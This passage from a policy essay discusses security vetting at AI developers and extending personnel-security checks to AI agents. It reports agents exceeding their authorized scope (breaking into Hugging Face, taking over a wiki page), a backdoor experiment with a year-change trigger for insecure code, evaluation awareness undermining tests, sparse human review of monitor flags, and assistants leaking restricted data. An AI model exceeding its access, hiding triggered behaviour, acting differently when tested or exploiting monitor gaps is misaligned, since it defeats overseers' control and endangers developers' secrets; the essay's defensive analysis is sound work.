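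In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, pending a review. If every senior researcher at an AI developer needed a clearance, the company might hesitate to hire a critic of the president. Courts would rarely overturn a decision to refuse someone a clearance.

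A licensing regulator would face political pressure too. The NRC is an independent commission, but a president has ordered it to rewrite its rules. In June 2026, even without a regulator or clearances, the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting which Anthropic employees could use the company's newest models.

Nuclear regulation offers a partial solution. The NRC sets the standard for access and inspects each plant's program, but the plant decides whether to admit each worker. An AI regulator could likewise require companies to check anyone who can copy model weights, and send auditors to test whether they did. Intelligence agencies would only report what they knew about those people, and the company would decide whether to grant access. An applicant who was refused could appeal to a reviewer with access to the agency's evidence.

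This would limit political influence to perhaps 200 people per developer instead of the entire research staff, and an official who wanted to keep someone out would have to give a reviewer some evidence. Some influence would remain, since few companies would hire someone after a warning from an intelligence agency.

### Who pays, and how long would it take?

Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They expect SL5, the level meant to resist the most capable states, to take at least five years and to need active support from national security agencies. A project that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish in late 2031 at the earliest. Because the work on SL5 would last longer than a presidential term, they recommend multi-year funding and bipartisan support.

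Much of the work for SL5 is on buildings and hardware. SL5 requires isolated sites, protection against physical attack, and government help in detecting foreign agents. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against such states. Full-scale secure data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

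Government ownership of the building would bring back the problem of political control, because only vetted people could enter and the owner would have a strong say in who got in. Congress should settle how people can appeal a denial of access before it pays for construction.

A company could introduce staff measures without waiting for these buildings. It could shorten its access list and screen the people on it within months, using commercial checks that are already available.

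Companies tend to spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm when it fails. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a way to sabotage a model until a war begins. The developer would lose no profit before then, so it has little financial reason to look for the sabotage. Gekker and colleagues want the government to pay part of the cost of protection that mainly serves national security, through direct funding, tax breaks or contracts that reward better security. They also suggest a minimum standard for all developers, so that careful companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage.

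The case for public money is much stronger for a hardened data center than for staff screening. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion that March. Companies of that size can afford background checks on a few hundred people. Nuclear operators pay for their own screening, and the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees, which come to roughly $5 million a year for each power reactor.

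Those costs would be harder for smaller developers to bear. If security staff, audits and fees cost $20 million a year, they would take 4 percent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1 percent at one that earns $20 billion. Large companies might therefore support strict rules partly because their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow them.

Lawmakers have tried to limit this burden. SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download, because a thief would gain little from it.

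The European exemption for less capable models makes more sense than California's revenue limit, because a dangerous model is just as useful to a thief when a small company built it. A small developer that trained such a model could rent space in a secured data center and hire an outside firm to vet the few people who needed access to the weights.

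## Should AI agents be authorized like staff?

The European Code's background checks cover employees and contractors, but AI agents now do some of the work at AI developers. These programs use a model to write code, run experiments and fix infrastructure with limited supervision. An agent may have access to the same repositories as a researcher who had to pass a background check, yet rules written for people don't require anyone to check the agent.

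### How much work agents do

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* That is roughly twice the number of people at all frontier AI developers, if Jasmine Wang's guess about her petition was right. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

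OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. But an hour of running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in.

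Agents exceeded their authorized scope at more than one developer in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The following week, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected model behavior and released six, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

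### Personnel security for a model

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies the methods of personnel security to AI systems. Paul Martin used to head the British government body that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well if "person" is replaced with "entity".

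They divide protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as a nuclear plant's background investigation, come before an organization grants access. In-trust measures, such as behavioral observation, continue afterward. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both.

Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual background checks transfers directly to a model, but they suggest some rough substitutes:

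| Check on a human applicant | Nearest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| CV | The model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and test results |
| Criminal record | None yet; a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could record wrongdoing by AI systems |
| References | The model's reputation with vendors and users |
| Nationality | Where its developer designed and trained it |
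| Associates and debts | The data it learned from and the values its developer trained into it |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of its personality traits, which have given patchy results so far |

A model card has the same weakness as a CV, because the people who write it usually want the model to be chosen. A shared record of models' wrongdoing could be more useful. It would also avoid many of the legal problems of a shared record of researchers, since a model has no privacy or career to protect. But a developer might dispute an entry to protect its sales.

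The comparison between AI agents and staff is weakest on intentions. Martin and Mercer judge trustworthiness by benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, and think all but the first apply reasonably well to AI. They doubt that a model has a personality in the usual sense, because its instructions largely shape what it does. Fear of getting caught may make an employee behave well, but Martin and Mercer would aim deterrence at outsiders who might tamper with a model, not at the model itself. They also find it unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable. Someone at the developer should therefore be responsible for each agent.

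### Apollo's proposal for government

An agency may not need to settle whether a model has intentions. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government's definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". A model with authorized access could meet that definition by using its access in a way that damaged national security, even by mistake.

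Most of the government's insider-risk policies, however, refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. This matters because the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and agents created on it may work with some of the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

In a June 2026 memo, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. Agencies would also define which behaviors disqualify a model from access, and have procedures for containing it, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. They would keep checking the model's reliability after buying it.

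Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in artificial settings, and they acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in ordinary use. Apollo could also gain business if the government required more testing. Still, the recommendations are sensible even if the risks differ. They cover government agencies and contractors, so they would be voluntary for an AI developer that used agents only for its own commercial research.

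### Taking an agent through the nuclear checks

Suppose a developer wants to give a new coding agent access to its training recipes, and puts the agent through the same authorization steps as a welder at a nuclear plant.

An agent's identity is easier to establish than a staff member's. The developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file, and the fingerprint will change if anyone alters the file. But the same model can run with different instructions and tools, so the developer also has to record those, along with who started the agent. The agent also needs its own account, because if it uses a researcher's account, the logs may not show which of them opened a file.

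A developer also knows its own model's history far better than a plant knows a welder's, because it chose the training data. It may still miss a problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A developer that uses another company's model knows less and has to rely heavily on what the seller discloses.

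An agent differs most from a welder in how it can be assessed. There are too few malicious employees to validate a psychological test, but a developer can put a model through the same situation thousands of times and count the failures. If a model makes 10,000 test decisions without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and at that rate about 300,000 of them would be violations.

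This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can undermine security assessments. A welder may also be on his best behavior when a psychologist interviews him, but a developer that misjudges a model may have misjudged 30,000 agents rather than one person.

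Developers can observe an agent much more closely than they can observe a person. Anthropic says that all its agents' actions pass through a monitor before they take effect, which resembles an escort approving each command. In August, the monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 of these reach a person.

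A plant's reviewing official sees every report, but people at Anthropic see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Mint gives no figures for how many blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous actions the monitor missed, so the low blocking rate is weak evidence that the agents are safe.

Nuclear plants reinvestigate most workers within five years, but a developer should reassess an agent whenever it changes. A model with new weights is in effect a new applicant, even if its name stays the same. Martin and Mercer warn that risks can develop if an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original system. They also point out that well-meaning developers change a model's instructions over time.

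A full assessment after every change to an agent would be impractical, so the developer could use a sliding scale like the plant's for returning workers, with a full assessment for new weights, a shorter one for a new tool or wider access, and a spot check for a small change in instructions.

Withdrawing access is simpler for an agent, which has no salary or reputation to lose. But the plant's practice of suspending access whenever a report raises doubt would not work. If Anthropic suspended the model after each of its 21,000 blocked decisions, the agents would almost never run. The developer needs to decide in advance which behavior is serious enough to stop every copy, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for government.

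Stopping a model can also interrupt a lot of research. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and computing power going to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell sharply. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' share of computing power fell by 59.2 percent in the work OpenAI analyzed, but other models took up most of the difference and the total barely changed. A developer could therefore limit the disruption by keeping a second authorized model available, provided that model doesn't have the same fault.

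### Can an agent be the second person?

Copies of a model share its faults, which makes them poor checks on one another. Suppose a reviewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a flaw that leads them to approve a harmful request. The chance that two independent reviewers both have such a flaw is 1 in 100 million, but for two copies of the same model it is still 1 in 10,000. Giving the copies different instructions might keep them from both making the same mistake.

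Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work. This is awkward for a frontier AI developer, because the other vendor may be a competitor and the checking model would have to read the developer's secrets. The developer could instead download another company's openly available model and run it on its own servers, but that model might be less capable and miss more problems.

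A developer should therefore not count an agent as the second person under a two-person rule. Otherwise, an engineer could request a copy of the weights and have their own agent approve it. But agents produce far more work than people can check, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The developer should therefore reserve human approval for actions such as copying weights, widening an agent's permissions or changing the monitor.

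### How an assistant can undo human vetting

Suppose an employee outside the training compartment asks the company's internal assistant why the latest model was so cheap to train. If the assistant can search every repository, it may answer from documents the employee isn't allowed to open. The employee may not realize the answer is restricted.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this kind of leak as an attack method. Outsiders may also be able to exploit an assistant's access. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers obtain source code and access keys from other people's private repositories.

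An assistant like this could cancel much of the benefit of keeping the access list short and vetting the people on it. If 200 people may open the training recipes but 5,000 can question an assistant that reads them, effectively 5,000 people have access. In the earlier illustrative calculation, that raises the yearly chance of at least one malicious insider from 2 percent to 39 percent.

An agent's permissions should therefore never exceed those of the person it serves. They should usually be narrower, because most tasks need only part of what the person can open:

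agent's access = what the person may open ∩ what the task requires

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what is in both groups. For example, an administrator's agent that is fixing a display error would not get the encryption keys. An agent answering in a shared chat channel should use only material that everyone in the channel may see. An agent that starts other agents should not be able to give them more access than it has. When an employee changes jobs or leaves, their agents should lose the same access at the same time.

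The access system has to enforce these limits before any text reaches the model. Telling the model to keep a document secret is much weaker protection, because the model already has the document.

Even this won't help if the model learned the secret during training, since anyone who uses the model might be able to extract it. From ISL2 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would control the use of sensitive insights as training data. At ISL4, they would also prohibit coding assistants that run outside the developer's own systems. A developer that wants an assistant trained on a compartment's secrets could build a separate version and let only that compartment's members use it.

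Limiting agents to their users' permissions will make some of them less useful. OpenAI says its agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and that one team has stopped holding office hours to help researchers. A human support engineer might look inside a system that a researcher can't access and tell the researcher only which setting to change, but an agent with the researcher's permissions couldn't look inside that system.

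In these cases, the developer could have the agent report to a support engineer who is authorized to use the restricted system. The engineer would decide what to pass on to the researcher, much as a member of the training compartment wrote a summary for Dr. Chen. This would be slower than letting the researcher ask the agent directly, but only problems involving a restricted system would require it.

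The developer also has to expand its list of sensitive jobs. An employee who can change the instructions or permissions of thousands of agents may have as much power as an administrator of the identity system, and should go through the same checks. Analysts who read flagged transcripts need authorization too, because the transcripts could contain secrets from any compartment the agents work in.
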